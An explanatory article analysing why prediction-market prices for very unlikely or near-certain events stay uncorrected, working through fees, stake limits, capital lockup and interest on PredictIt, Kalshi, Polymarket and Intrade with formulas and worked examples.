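# Why prediction market prices stop short of 0 and 100: fees, stake limits and locked-up money

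## Who corrects a wrong price, and why they stop early

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payouts depend on future events, such as who wins an election, how a court rules or when an AI model is released. Newspapers and researchers quote the prices as forecasts, and on average these have compared well with polls and statistical models. The prices are least reliable near 0 and 100. A contract on an event that almost nobody expects can trade at 5 cents on the dollar for months, and one on a near-certainty can stay at 95. Much of the reason is the cost to a trader of correcting such a price.

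A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. One of them always wins and the other pays nothing, so a pair is worth $1 and the two prices add up to about $1. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) describes how a program on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, holds one dollar's worth of digital currency behind every pair. Selling Yes at 5 cents is therefore the same bet as buying No at 95 cents.

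People can read the price as a probability because traders who disagree with it push it toward their own estimates. Suppose Yes costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event is 40% likely. Each contract is then worth 40 cents on average to that trader, who expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Buying raises the price, and the expected gain shrinks to nothing as the price nears 40. Theory supports reading prices as odds less firmly than everyday use suggests. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that the practice had little theoretical basis. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replies that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. Even so, the price still depends on people who can profit by trading on what they believe.

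Traders who bet against an overpriced long shot earn little on the money they put up. Before the 2020 US election, the political betting site PredictIt priced a Republican victory in California at more than 5 cents, which puzzled a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Anyone who thought the true chance was close to zero could push the price down only by buying No at about 95 cents, which would pay a dollar if the Republicans lost. A Yes buyer put up only about 5 cents, so sceptics had to spend about $19 to match each dollar spent on Yes.

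Fees, position limits and capital lockup make that 5-cent gain less attractive. Sites charge either a profit fee on the gain from a winning contract or a withdrawal fee on all money taken off the site, including the original deposit. A position limit caps how much one trader may stake on a contract, so even a trader who is certain can move the price only so far. The 95 cents also stays locked up until the question resolves or the trader sells.

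PredictIt had fees, stake limits and locked-up money. Its help page, *Your profit and our fee*, lists a 10% fee on the profit from every winning contract, with nothing back for losing ones, and a 5% fee on withdrawals. The stake limit was $850 per contract until 2025, when a new agreement with the US regulator raised it to $3,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025).

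### The field at 112

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had bet on sports and traded for a living, listed general conditions for a working market in a 2018 essay, *Prediction Markets: When Do They Work?* A market needs a precisely worded question, a quick resolution, a good chance of resolving at all, little risk that insiders know the answer, and some source of disagreement or casual money to trade against. On quick resolution, Mowshowitz gave a rule of thumb from sports that bettors usually wager about a tenth as much on a team's win total for the season as on one of its ordinary games.

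In *Free Money at PredictIt?* (September 2019), Mowshowitz looked at the market on who would win the 2020 Democratic nomination. Elizabeth Warren stood at 50 cents, Joe Biden at 21, Andrew Yang at 10, Bernie Sanders at 8, Pete Buttigieg at 6, Hillary Clinton at 5, Kamala Harris at 4, Tulsi Gabbard at 3 and Amy Klobuchar at 2, with three more candidates at 1 cent each. Only one person can win the nomination, so the prices should add up to no more than 100 cents. They added up to 112, and a seller who accepted the best available offers could get 111 immediately. A July 2020 post by aphyer, *Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)*, works out which beliefs about a single contract leave a trader no way to profit.

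Clinton was not running. Mowshowitz called Clinton's price of 5 cents "complete insanity" and attributed Yang's 10 cents to the internet. With Clinton at 1 cent and Yang at 5, which Mowshowitz considered generous to both, the prices would have summed to 102. Prices in the market on the presidency itself were further from 100, summing to 114, though a seller could collect only 110.

A trader can profit by buying No on all twelve Democrats. The set costs $12.00 less $1.11, or $10.89. Eleven of the twelve contracts must pay, which brings in $11.00 and leaves a profit of 11 cents whoever is nominated. Traders call a set of bets that gains in every outcome an arbitrage. This one ties up very little money because the site holds back only the most a trader could lose across a linked group of contracts. In a worked example from PredictIt, a customer has paid $4.00 for five No contracts on one state.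 When the customer buys four No contracts on another state for 75 cents each, the account goes up by 90 cents, because the two bets cannot both lose.

To explain why the money was still there, Mowshowitz pointed first to the $850 limit, which the site did not relax for arbitrage. The other reason, which applies to any market, is that traders earn almost nothing from moving a price the last bit of the way to the right level. They stop once the remaining profit no longer justifies the time, trouble and capital. That point can be very close to the right price in the stock market, but it is much further away on a small betting site.

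Mowshowitz also thought that contracts on anything less likely than about 40% tend to cost too much, and that the overcharge, as a share of the price, grows as the chance shrinks. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. On Mowshowitz's account, people who sell a 7-cent contract are treating it like a bond, not asserting that the true chance is 5%. They put up 93 cents, collect 7 cents of interest when the question resolves, and accept a small risk of default. If so, the price of a longshot partly reflects the interest sellers want for waiting, and it can stay too high even when they all know it is.

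### What the fee takes

PredictIt charged its 10% fee contract by contract, so a trader who bought No on all twelve contracts would still pay it on the eleven that won. The essay was therefore wrong to present arbitrage as the way around the fee, which it described as something a trader pays after taking a risk and winning.

Call the sum of the prices S, the profit fee f, and the price of the eventual winner w. Before fees the set gains S − 1. Each winning No contract earns a profit equal to the price of the candidate who lost, so the profits open to the fee come to S − w, and the site takes f times that. What remains is

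net gain = S − 1 − f(S − w) = (1 − f)S − 1 + fw.

With S at 1.11 and f at 0.10, the gain per set depends heavily on who wins:

| Nominee | Price sold at | Net gain per set, before the withdrawal fee |
|---|---|---|
| Warren | 49 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Biden | 21 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Yang | 10 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Clinton | 5 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Any 1-cent candidate | 1 cent | 0.0 cents |

Biden won the nomination, so the 11 cents shrank to 2. Had the party chosen someone not on the list, all twelve contracts would have paid and the set would have gained about a dollar. Selling the presidential field at 110 could have lost money on these terms. The formula gives a gain only if the winner had been priced above 10 cents, and a loss of nearly a cent if a 1-cent candidate had won. A win by Biden, priced at 13 cents, would have left the seller about a third of a cent.

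Readers raised the fee in the comments on the essay. One linked to an older calculation in which even apparently ironclad trades of this sort lost money. The calculation's author then replied and partly agreed with Mowshowitz, because PredictIt had since changed how much money it held back, which made selling cheap contracts much more attractive. The author roughly estimated that the trade was now "a few percent good", perhaps enough to cover the withdrawal fee. Mowshowitz accepted the correction and promised to edit the essay. Based on the written rules, the site seemed to give sellers their gain at once without setting aside the fee they would owe later. If so, they would have to pay most of the cash back. Selling at 112 still made "quite the tiny profit", which fitted the view that prices have to be very wrong before anyone bothers to fix them.

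Mowshowitz was probably wrong about when PredictIt took its fee. In the site's two-state example, the second bet stands to make a dollar but the credit is 90 cents, so the site had already counted the fee. Another commenter's account also suggests this. That reader bought 65 No contracts on each of the major candidates, whose prices added up to more than 110 cents, and received 43 cents. If the site had ignored the fee, it would have credited more than $6.50.

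A seller could do better than the table shows. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, show that buying slightly more No contracts on the favourites than on the longshots evens out the fee, so the gain is the same whoever wins. At the Democratic prices above, a seller using their weights would buy about 105 No contracts on Warren for every 100 on a 1-cent candidate and lock in roughly 2.8 cents per set. That agrees with the commenter's "few percent". Under the $850 limit, the whole trade would gain about $24.

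### Where the prices came to rest

Traders who sell equal numbers of shares in every candidate have no reason to continue once the combined price falls to the level where their net gain is zero. With a 10% fee and the cheapest candidate at 1 cent, Stershic and Gujral put that level at $1.11, almost exactly the total Mowshowitz found for the Democratic field. In a field with a favourite as strong as Warren, sellers who varied the number of shares by candidate could have continued until the total fell to about $1.08.

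The profit fee seems to explain much of why the Democratic field stayed overpriced between October 2018 and January 2020. The candidates' closing prices added up to more than $1.10 on 349 of 462 days, and to more than $1.20 on only 31. After the fee, a trader who sold the same number of shares in every candidate could have made more than 10 cents per set on just 14 days. The fee does not explain everything, because the gain after the fee still exceeded 5 cents on 136 days. Some of that gain may never have been available, since the figures use closing prices and a trader could not necessarily have sold at all of them at once. The stake limit probably explains some of the rest.

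For contrast, Stershic and Gujral looked at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that takes no cut of profits. Its prices for the 2016 Democratic nomination added up to more than $1.10 on 2 days out of 183. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of fees, because other features of the Iowa market also help to keep the total near a dollar. Iowa listed two Democrats and a "rest of field" contract, while PredictIt listed ten candidates. Iowa also priced contracts in tenths of a cent and allowed automated trading. Intrade, a commercial exchange that has since closed, had automated traders too. *Fee-Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets* (Sethi, 2016) describes one account there that traded close to four million contracts in the 2012 presidential cycle for a profit of $62,000, typically selling several candidates in the same instant. PredictIt blocked such programs, and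 *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) lists that restriction and the high fees among the things that severely limited what a trader could earn there.

A fee does not push prices up by itself. Prices in PredictIt's Republican field for 2020 never added up to more than $1.10 in those 462 days, even though the market had the same 10% fee. People first have to want to buy the longshots, as many did with Yang. The fee then determines how far their buying can push the total above a dollar before other traders can profit by selling to them.

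The fee leaves more room for prices to add up to more than a dollar when the odds are lopsided. Sethi gives an example with two possible answers. If both contracts trade at 53 cents, buying No on each costs 94 cents in total and the fee is a little over 5 cents whichever answer is right. That leaves a small profit, so traders will push the prices down. Prices of 99 and 10 cents can stand indefinitely, even though they add up to 109 cents rather than 106. The two No contracts cost 91 cents, but if the unlikely answer comes true, the trader makes 99 cents on one contract, owes the site nearly 10 cents of that, and ends up losing about a cent overall. Sethi proposed charging the fee on a trader's net profit in the whole market instead. Stershic and Gujral's algebra supports this proposal. Under that rule, any sum above a dollar leaves a profit, so traders would keep buying No until the excess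 was gone.

The figure of 111 is therefore specific to how PredictIt charges fees. Polymarket handles the same trade differently. In a race between A, B and C, a No on A plus a No on B pays the same as a dollar plus a Yes on C, as *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. Polymarket lets traders convert the first bundle into the second before the event resolves, so someone who sells an overpriced field there doesn't have to wait for the result.

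None of this helps a trader who thinks only one price is wrong. Someone who thought only Clinton was overpriced would have bought No at 95 cents, with no other position to offset it. PredictIt would have held all 95 cents until the nomination and taken half a cent of the 5-cent gain. It would then have charged a 5% withdrawal fee, which would have exceeded the remaining 4.5 cents of profit. Mowshowitz's way to avoid the withdrawal fee was to leave winnings on the site and bet them again. The essay lists several more contracts of this kind, including 12 cents on Clinton entering the race at all, 8 on Michelle Obama and 5 on Oprah Winfrey. Mowshowitz thought they were good bets, except that each one ties up capital.

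## Calculating the range that fees and stake limits leave uncorrected

The calculation used to rule out a one-off bet against Clinton works for any price and any belief about the probability, and it gives the range of prices that nobody can profit by correcting.

Take a trader who thinks an event has probability p and buys No at price q. If the event doesn't happen, the contract pays $1. PredictIt takes 10% of the profit, which is 1 − q, so the trader has 0.9 + 0.1q left. Withdrawing that costs another 5%. If the event does happen, the trader loses the whole stake. On average the purchase breaks even when

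q = (1 − p) × 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1q),

which rearranges to

q = 0.855(1 − p) / [1 − 0.095(1 − p)].

This is the trader's break-even price. For an impossible event, p is 0 and q is 94.5 cents. Nobody with a fresh deposit gains by paying more than that for No, so Yes can stay at 5.5 cents.

For someone buying Yes, the formula is the same with p in place of 1 − p. If the true chance is 2%, Yes buyers gain only when Yes costs less than 1.7 cents, and No buyers gain only when Yes costs more than 7.6 cents. Between those prices is the no-trade band, where a trader who knows the true chance has no reason to trade. If the true chance is 50%, the band runs from 44.9 to 55.1 cents. These figures assume that the trader uses a deposit for one bet, holds the bet until the question resolves, and cares only about the average result.

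Running the calculation backwards shows which beliefs fit a given price. A PredictIt price of 5 cents fits any probability from zero to 5.8%. This range explains most of the puzzle of the California contract, which was priced just above 5 cents.

### The two fees apart

The two fees have very different effects near zero. The table gives the lowest and highest Yes prices, in cents, that would go uncorrected under each fee.

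| True probability | Profit fee only | Withdrawal fee only | Both fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0–5.0 | 0–5.5 |
| 2% | 1.8–2.2 | 1.9–6.9 | 1.7–7.6 |
| 10% | 9.1–11.0 | 9.5–14.5 | 8.6–15.9 |
| 50% | 47.4–52.6 | 47.5–52.5 | 44.9–55.1 |

A profit fee takes only a share of a trader's gain, so it can't make a certain win unprofitable. Its effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With a profit fee f and no withdrawal fee, the highest Yes price at which buying No has no expected profit has odds equal to the true odds divided by 1 − f. For example, a 2% chance has odds of 1 to 49, which a 10% fee raises to 1 to 44.1, or a price of 2.2 cents. If the true chance is zero, this highest price is also zero.

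The withdrawal fee applies to the stake as well as the gain, and near zero the traders who would correct too high a price, by buying No, have the larger stake. A No buyer who puts up 95 cents to win 5 will almost certainly get a dollar back and pay about 5 cents to withdraw it. Someone who buys Yes at 2 cents pays a similar fee after a win, but wins so rarely that the average cost is a tenth of a cent. When the true probability is 2%, the price can therefore stay more than 5 cents too high but only about a third of a cent too low. The reverse holds near 100, where a contract with a true probability of 98% can trade as low as 92.4 cents.

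The withdrawal fee matters less to people who already have money on PredictIt. They will pay 5% to take it out whether or not they place another bet, so the factor of 0.95 applies to their money either way and cancels. Stershic and Gujral leave the fee out of their arbitrage calculations for this reason. For a newcomer who would join only to correct one price, the highest uncorrected price for an impossible event is 5.5 cents. If the newcomer instead plans ten bets in a row before withdrawing, the fee is about half a percent per bet, and the highest price falls to 0.6 cents.

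The July 2020 post on PredictIt's limits calculated the range for a contract priced nearer the middle, on Donald Trump's re-election. Yes cost 40 cents and No cost 61, so even before fees, a trader whose estimate lay between 39% and 40% could not expect to profit from either. The profit fee widens that range to 36.5–42.6%, and the withdrawal fee widens it further to 33.2–44.8%. Adding about 2% for having the money locked up for four months brings it to 31.8–45.7%. With income tax at 35% and no deduction for losses, the range runs from below 25% to above 50%, though the author was unsure of the tax rules.

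Commenters objected that this was a fault of PredictIt and weak evidence about prediction markets in general. At the time, Betfair, a British betting exchange, took 2% of winnings and charged nothing for withdrawals. Its quotes on Trump implied about a 36% chance, and after commission, only people who put his chances between roughly 35% and 36.4% could not expect to profit from a bet either way. Customers could also bet tens of thousands of pounds there. One commenter thought the two sites' prices were close enough to show that PredictIt's fees weren't distorting its prices much, but another considered the gap between 40% and 35% a real difference.

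The band gives the largest error that can go uncorrected, and the actual error may be much smaller. But Betfair's 36% was well inside PredictIt's band, so even a PredictIt trader who trusted Betfair completely couldn't have profited by closing the gap. Americans also had trouble getting legal access to Betfair, where they might otherwise have corrected the price.

### What the stake limit adds

A position limit does not change break-even prices. If No is worth buying at 92 cents, it is worth buying whether the limit is $850 or $850,000. But the limit does reduce how much a trader can earn by being right.

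Suppose a contract on an impossible event trades at 8 cents, as Michelle Obama's did on Mowshowitz's list. Under the old $850 limit, a sceptic could buy 924 No contracts at 92 cents. The sceptic would gain $21 after both fees if they deposited new money for the trade, or about $67 if they used money that was already on the site and left it there.

Because the limit is on dollars staked, it also favours people buying the longshot. A Yes buyer can get 10,625 contracts at 8 cents for $850, and each must be matched by a No contract at 92 cents. That takes between eleven and twelve sceptics who each stake the limit, whereas one well-funded sceptic could do it if there were no limit.

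In an ordinary financial market, a fund can spend millions on research because it can invest billions on the result. The 2020 post estimated that someone who thought Trump had a 50% chance, and staked $800 on that view, had an expected gain of about $75. Someone who knew for certain that Trump would lose could make about $250 after tax. Neither sum would pay for much research. A commenter replied that they had made around $30,000 on PredictIt in five months, partly by trading many contracts and partly by reselling them as prices moved. A skilled trader could therefore earn a living there, but only by spreading their effort over many questions, with little to gain from studying any one closely.

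The $850 stake limit capped profits even on bets with no risk. On 6 April 2016, the best offers for eight possible winners of that year's presidential election added up to 121 cents. Stershic and Gujral calculate that a trader who weighted the contracts correctly could lock in 13 cents per set after the profit fee. At the limit, the total profit was about $113.

Errors of this size lasted a long time. PredictIt's presidential prices added up to more than $1.20 on 433 of 782 days in the 2016 cycle, while those on the Iowa Electronic Markets never did in 707 days. Prices also exceeded that total on 271 of 664 days in PredictIt's Democratic nomination market and 391 of 664 in its Republican one, but on no days in Iowa's nomination markets. The nomination comparison makes Iowa look better than it should, because Iowa's data start only in January 2016, after PredictIt's worst months.

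Fees and limits can't explain most of those days. In October 2015, PredictIt stopped holding back more money than a trader could lose across linked contracts. The totals then fell steeply, although the fees and the $850 limit hadn't changed. In a regression that also accounts for trading volume and the number of candidates, the arbitrage profit was about 55 cents per set lower after the change. Locked-up money was apparently the larger obstacle until then. From December 2015, the profit after fees in the two nomination markets was generally close to zero or below it, although the Republican prices still added up to more than a dollar. One would expect such prices if the profit fee were the main remaining cost.

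Iowa's limit was tighter, at $500 for a trader's whole account, but it did less harm because traders could sell a complete set of contracts back to the exchange and start again. PredictIt traders had to keep their contracts until they closed the position or the question resolved, so those who reached the limit could not buy more until then.

On PredictIt, a tenfold rise in daily volume was associated with about 2.4 cents more arbitrage profit, and each extra candidate with about 3.7 cents more. These correlations are what one would expect if casual buyers could arrive faster than a limited group of sceptics could sell to them. PredictIt's whole-cent pricing probably also contributed to the increase per candidate. A candidate with one chance in a thousand still costs at least 1 cent, so ten such candidates add at least 10 cents to a total that should rise by 1 cent.

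In a letter of 14 July 2025, the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), tied PredictIt's new limit to the most that one person may give a federal candidate per election. The election authorities adjust that amount for inflation every two years. PredictIt's help page *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy* confirms that the limit is $3,500. With that limit, the Michelle Obama trade would now earn a newcomer $85.

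The same letter removed a rule that no more than 5,000 people could hold a contract at once. PredictIt's lawyers had told the regulator that popular contracts filled up, shut out new traders and then could not trade at market prices. Outsiders who doubted the price of a full contract had no way to bet against it. PredictIt is still allowed to list only political questions. In March 2026 its parent company sold a separate, fully licensed exchange. Breen, in *Underdog Acquires Aristotle Exchange To Bring Prediction Markets In-House*, reports that PredictIt was not part of the sale and is operating as before.

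### Where in the band the price settles

A fee alone does not raise prices, as PredictIt's Republican field for 2020 showed. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan (2023) finds that common fees push the prices of unlikely events slightly below their true probabilities.

In Whelan's model, traders disagree about the chance of an event, but their average belief is correct. Each trader is risk-averse and maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they bet more when the expected gain is large and less when the outcome is more variable. Without fees, the price equals the true probability. Whelan then adds a flat fee of 1 cent per contract, which both sides pay. Anyone whose belief is within a cent of the price stops trading, and these are the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

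The remaining traders cut back unevenly. A trader who buys Yes at 10 cents now pays 11, which makes the bet noticeably riskier for its size. A trader who buys No pays 91 cents instead of 90, which makes the bet slightly less risky. Given the same gap between belief and price, a Yes buyer wants about 16% fewer contracts than a No buyer. The price has to fall until buyers want equal numbers of Yes and No contracts. For the cheapest contracts, the price ends up about 15% below the true probability, so a contract worth 1 cent would trade at roughly 0.85 cents.

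Under the formula that the US exchange Kalshi uses, the gap is only about 3%, and a 7% fee on winnings distorts prices slightly less overall. Whelan found one arrangement that raises longshot prices above the true probability, though only by a few percent. In it, the exchange charges only winners, at a lower rate for cheap contracts. Buyers of cheap contracts still lose the largest share of their money in every version, because even a small fee is large next to a small stake. With the flat fee they lose about 25% even though they buy below the true probability, so returns show a favourite-longshot bias without any overpricing.

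This result is compatible with the band, because Whelan's model leaves out the buyers who push up the prices of longshots. For an event with a 2% chance, beliefs in the model range from almost zero to just under 4%. Nobody in the model thinks the chance is 8%, so nobody bids 7 cents. Real markets have buyers who would, because they overestimate the chance, enjoy a cheap gamble or support the candidate.

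Evidence from actual exchanges also suggests that something besides fees raises these prices. *On prices and returns in commercial prediction markets* (2023), the published version of Whelan's paper, notes that adding contract fees to its otherwise ideal market does not produce the overpriced longshots that researchers had found on Intrade. In *Makers and Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan find that cheap contracts on Kalshi win far less often than their buyers need to break even after fees.

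### Fees in force in late 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket now charge according to the price of the contract. An early Kalshi fee schedule filed with the regulator sets the fee for C contracts at price P, in dollars, at

0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

rounded up to the next cent. InGame, a gambling news site, lists the same formula in a comparison updated in September 2026. It is highest at 50 cents, where a contract costs 1.75 cents to trade, and almost vanishes at both ends. At 1 cent or 99 cents it comes to 7 cents per hundred contracts. Rounding matters only for tiny orders. A single No contract at 99 cents carries a fee of 1 cent, the whole of the possible gain. An order that the exchange fills in small pieces doesn't pay for rounding many times over, because, as Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains, the exchange keeps a running total across the order.

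That fee applies to traders who accept an offer already on the exchange. Traders who post offers pay a quarter as much in the markets where Kalshi charges them. They used to pay a flat quarter of a cent per contract, which was a quarter of the stake for a buyer of 1-cent contracts. The professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained about the flat charge's effect on golf markets, where most players are longshots, and InGame reports that Kalshi replaced it with a version of its main formula.

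Polymarket runs separate exchanges for American and other customers, and sources conflict on the American exchange's fees. Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*, in a copy from April 2026, sets the fee at 0.10% of the money paid for the contracts, with a minimum of a tenth of a cent per trade. The newer InGame comparison gives 0.05 × P × (1 − P). The difference hardly matters near zero, since the fee for buying a No contract at 95 cents is less than a quarter of a cent on either schedule. The international exchange uses the same kind of formula, with rates that vary by subject from 0.03 for sports to 0.072 for cryptocurrency, and charges nothing on geopolitics. Prediction Hunt's *Polymarket Fees 2026* puts the highest fee on technology and politics at 1%, which implies a rate of 0.04.

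PredictIt appears to have kept its old fees, which a 2026 table from Prediction Hunt still lists.

| Exchange | Fee for accepting an offer | Highest price for an impossible event | Band around a true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, deposit used once | 10% of profit, 5% of withdrawals | 5.5 cents | 1.7–7.6 cents |
| PredictIt, money already on the site | 10% of profit | 0 | 1.8–2.2 cents |
| Kalshi | 0.07 × P × (1 − P) | 0 | 1.9–2.1 cents |
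| Polymarket US | 0.05 × P × (1 − P) | 0 | 1.9–2.1 cents |
| Polymarket international, technology | 0.04 × P × (1 − P) | 0 | 1.9–2.1 cents |

The zeros ignore rounding and the smallest price step, which can leave a last cent or fraction of a cent in place.

The uncorrected range can differ between customers trading the same contract. Robinhood, a stockbroking app that passes orders to Kalshi, charges a flat 2 cents per contract, so its users gain nothing by betting against an impossible event priced at 2 cents or less. Kalshi's direct customers can still profit at those prices, and the price depends on whichever traders have the lowest costs and enough money to act. A direct customer who buys No at 95 cents on an impossible event keeps about 4.7 cents of the 5-cent gain after trading fees, so those fees would not explain a Yes price that stayed at 5 cents on Kalshi for months.

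## Adding the cost of locked-up money

The wait for a payout can keep a price too high even on an exchange that charges almost no fees. Someone who pays 95 cents for No on an impossible event, with a year to go, earns about 5%. A US Treasury bill, a short-term loan to the government, pays about 4% with much less risk, as Parry points out in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026). Many traders wouldn't tie up their money for about one extra percentage point.

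Call the trader's required return r and the time to resolution T, in years. A No contract pays 1 − p on average when the question resolves. Ignoring fees, a trader who wants to earn r a year will pay at most

q = (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

for it today, and Yes can stay as high as 1 − q. If traders require 5%, an impossible event can stand at 4.8 cents with one year to run and at 17.7 cents with four.

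A Yes buyer also has to wait, so will pay at most p / (1 + r)^T. For an event with a 2% chance, the no-trade band runs from 1.9 to 6.7 cents with a year to go, and from 1.6 to 19.4 cents with four years to go. The band extends further above 2 cents than below it because the cost of waiting, like PredictIt's withdrawal fee, applies to the whole stake, and a No buyer stakes much more than a Yes buyer. A year's wait at 5% costs a trader almost exactly as much as the withdrawal fee.

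Unlike a fee, the cost of waiting shrinks every day. With a month left, a contract on an impossible event can trade at only 0.4 cents. A longshot's price may therefore drift down for months without any news or anyone changing their mind.

### Interest on positions

An exchange can offset the cost by paying interest on the money it holds. If it pays interest on open positions at an annual rate i, the most a No buyer will pay rises by a factor of (1 + i)^T. At 4% interest, the highest Yes price that could go uncorrected for an impossible event over four years falls from 17.7 cents to 3.8. The table gives this highest price in cents.

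| Time to resolution | 5% required, no interest | 5% required, 4% interest | 10% required, no interest | 10% required, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 4.8 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 years | 9.3 | 1.9 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 years | 17.7 | 3.8 | 31.7 | 20.1 |

As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and on open positions in any contract to customers in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. A customer who buys No at 95 cents on an impossible event makes about 8.5% over a year, including interest and after the trading fee. If Yes stays at 5 cents that long, either traders want a return of more than 8.5% or some of them think the event could happen.

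Polymarket pays 4% interest, but only on contracts it selects. A March 2026 copy of its terms lists 13 events: four on the 2028 US presidential race, three on the 2026 midterms, five on whether a national leader would leave office before 2027, and one on a ceasefire in Ukraine. The midterms have since settled three, and six more expire at the end of December, which leaves the four on 2028 unless Polymarket has added others. Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader who buys a four-year contract can't count on four years of interest.

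Interest helps because a Yes and a No contract together cost a dollar now but pay that dollar only when the market resolves. A commenter on Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025) suggested letting the two prices add up to less than a dollar. If a one-year pair cost 95.2 cents, No on an impossible event could trade at 95.2 cents and Yes at zero, and the ratio of the prices would give the true odds. Another commenter wanted exchanges to put traders' stakes into Treasury bills and pay out the winnings plus interest.

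### Which way waiting pushes the price

The band gives only the limits on the price. Page and Clemen (2013) modelled where the price settles when traders dislike waiting, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Traders in their model care only about the average gain. They bet their whole budget on Yes or No if either looks worth the wait, and otherwise stay out.

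Suppose traders need 10% more at resolution than they put in today, and Yes costs 20 cents. A Yes buyer has to think the chance is above 22%. A No buyer pays 80 cents and needs an average payout of 88 cents, so they have to think the chance is below 12%. Without the wait, the dividing line for both sides would be 20%. The wait therefore deters No buyers who put the chance between 12% and 20%, but only those Yes buyers who put it between 20% and 22%. For most ordinary spreads of opinion, the No side loses more money than the Yes side, and the price of Yes has to rise until the two balance. Above 50 cents, the same process pushes the price down.

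In Whelan's model, by contrast, fees push the prices of unlikely events slightly below their true probabilities. His flat fee is the same for both sides, so it takes a larger share of the Yes buyer's smaller stake. The cost of waiting instead grows with the stake. At a price of 10 cents, a year's wait at 10% costs the Yes buyer 1 cent and the No buyer 9, so No buyers cut back more. Risk aversion doesn't explain the difference, because waiting still raised the prices of longshots when Page and Clemen simulated risk-averse traders like Whelan's.

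They then checked prices against outcomes in 1,787 Intrade markets, with more than 500,000 trades in total. Almost all the markets ran for at least a month. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger more than 100 days before a market closed, as the model predicts. They were also larger in politics, where a 20-cent contract paid out only 10.9% of the time, and the model doesn't explain that.

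People also learn more about an event as it approaches, which could improve prices by itself. Page and Clemen acknowledge this, and their data don't separate the two effects. They also tested whether traders could have profited from the errors. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below it returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

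A good trader could have reason to demand that rate, even if it sounds high. Someone who makes 2% on each short-term bet earns more than 10% over five of them, and gives that up by putting the money into a one-year contract. Page and Clemen offer this as one reason the bias survived on Intrade even though the exchange paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

Their model fails for prices near 0 and 100. If savings accounts pay 5%, then under the model nobody should trade below 5 cents or above 95 on a contract with a year or more to run. Intrade's customers did trade at those prices, and prices close to 0 and 100 seemed fairly accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that much of this trading came from gamblers, or from people using the price to send a message. Some sceptics may also have already had cash on the exchange earning nothing. If they had no better bet in mind and didn't plan to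 withdraw the money soon, they might have accepted a return close to zero.

### Betting on the Second Coming

In March 2025 Polymarket opened a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. The contract comes close to isolating the cost of waiting, because hardly any trader thought the event had a real chance. Traders also had no need to fear better-informed opponents, as Davies (2026) notes in *Betting on Jesus Can Save You From Insiders*. The price of Yes reached 5 cents and within three days had settled at about 3 cents. With nine months to go and a required return of 4%, the formula gives 2.9 cents.

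According to Neyman, a sceptic would have needed more than $1 million to buy enough No to push Yes down to 1 cent. That money would have been locked up until the end of the year to win about $13,000. A commenter calculated that No at 97.3 cents paid about 3.6% a year, when a one-year Treasury bill paid 4%.

According to Neyman, who got the explanation from a friend who trades on Polymarket, people bought Yes because they were betting that other traders would need cash. Someone who had paid 97 cents for No might later see a contract at 70 cents that they thought was worth 85, and gladly sell the No at 95, at a small loss, to buy it. If enough No holders wanted their money back at once, Yes could rise to 6 cents without anyone thinking Jesus was any more likely to return, and anyone who had bought Yes at 3 cents could double their money.

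Something similar had happened in the 2024 US election. In late October, contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky traded at about 0.3 cents, as did contracts on Donald Trump winning safe Democratic ones. On election day these prices jumped to about 1.5 cents, which Neyman attributed to holders of No being desperate for cash to bet elsewhere. People who had bought the week before could sell for five times what they had paid, even though Neyman put Harris's chance of winning Kentucky at 0.1%.

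The effect was larger further from the vote. In June 2024, a bet on the Democrats winning Kentucky cost 6.5 cents, though Neyman put their true chance at about 1%. On that estimate, people who declined to buy No were passing up a return of about 16% a year. If the true chance was 3%, the return would have been about 10%. But if 16% was the going rate of return on Polymarket, an impossible event could have traded at 13.8 cents a year before the market settled.

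One commenter still doubted that buying Yes was a good trade, because the price should fall toward zero as the year passes. The buyer would lose a little every day while waiting for a rush for cash that may never come. The buyer may also struggle to sell in a thin market, and has to trust the exchange in the meantime. Another commenter recalled that someone had proposed the same trade on a play-money market in 1998, and that some people profited from it in 2002.

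Rewards for posting orders probably also explain some of the buying. Polymarket pays traders who keep offers open on its exchange. When the price is between 10 and 90 cents, a trader who posts offers on only one side can still earn a reduced reward. Outside that range, the reward depends on the weaker side, so a trader has to offer to both buy and sell Yes. This gives traders a reason to bid for a contract that everyone expects to be worthless. A leading user of Manifold, a mostly play-money site, claimed to know the largest holders of Yes, called them very smart, and said their reasoning was based partly on the need for cash and partly on the rewards. This account is second-hand, but the other explanations have even less support from the people who placed the bets.

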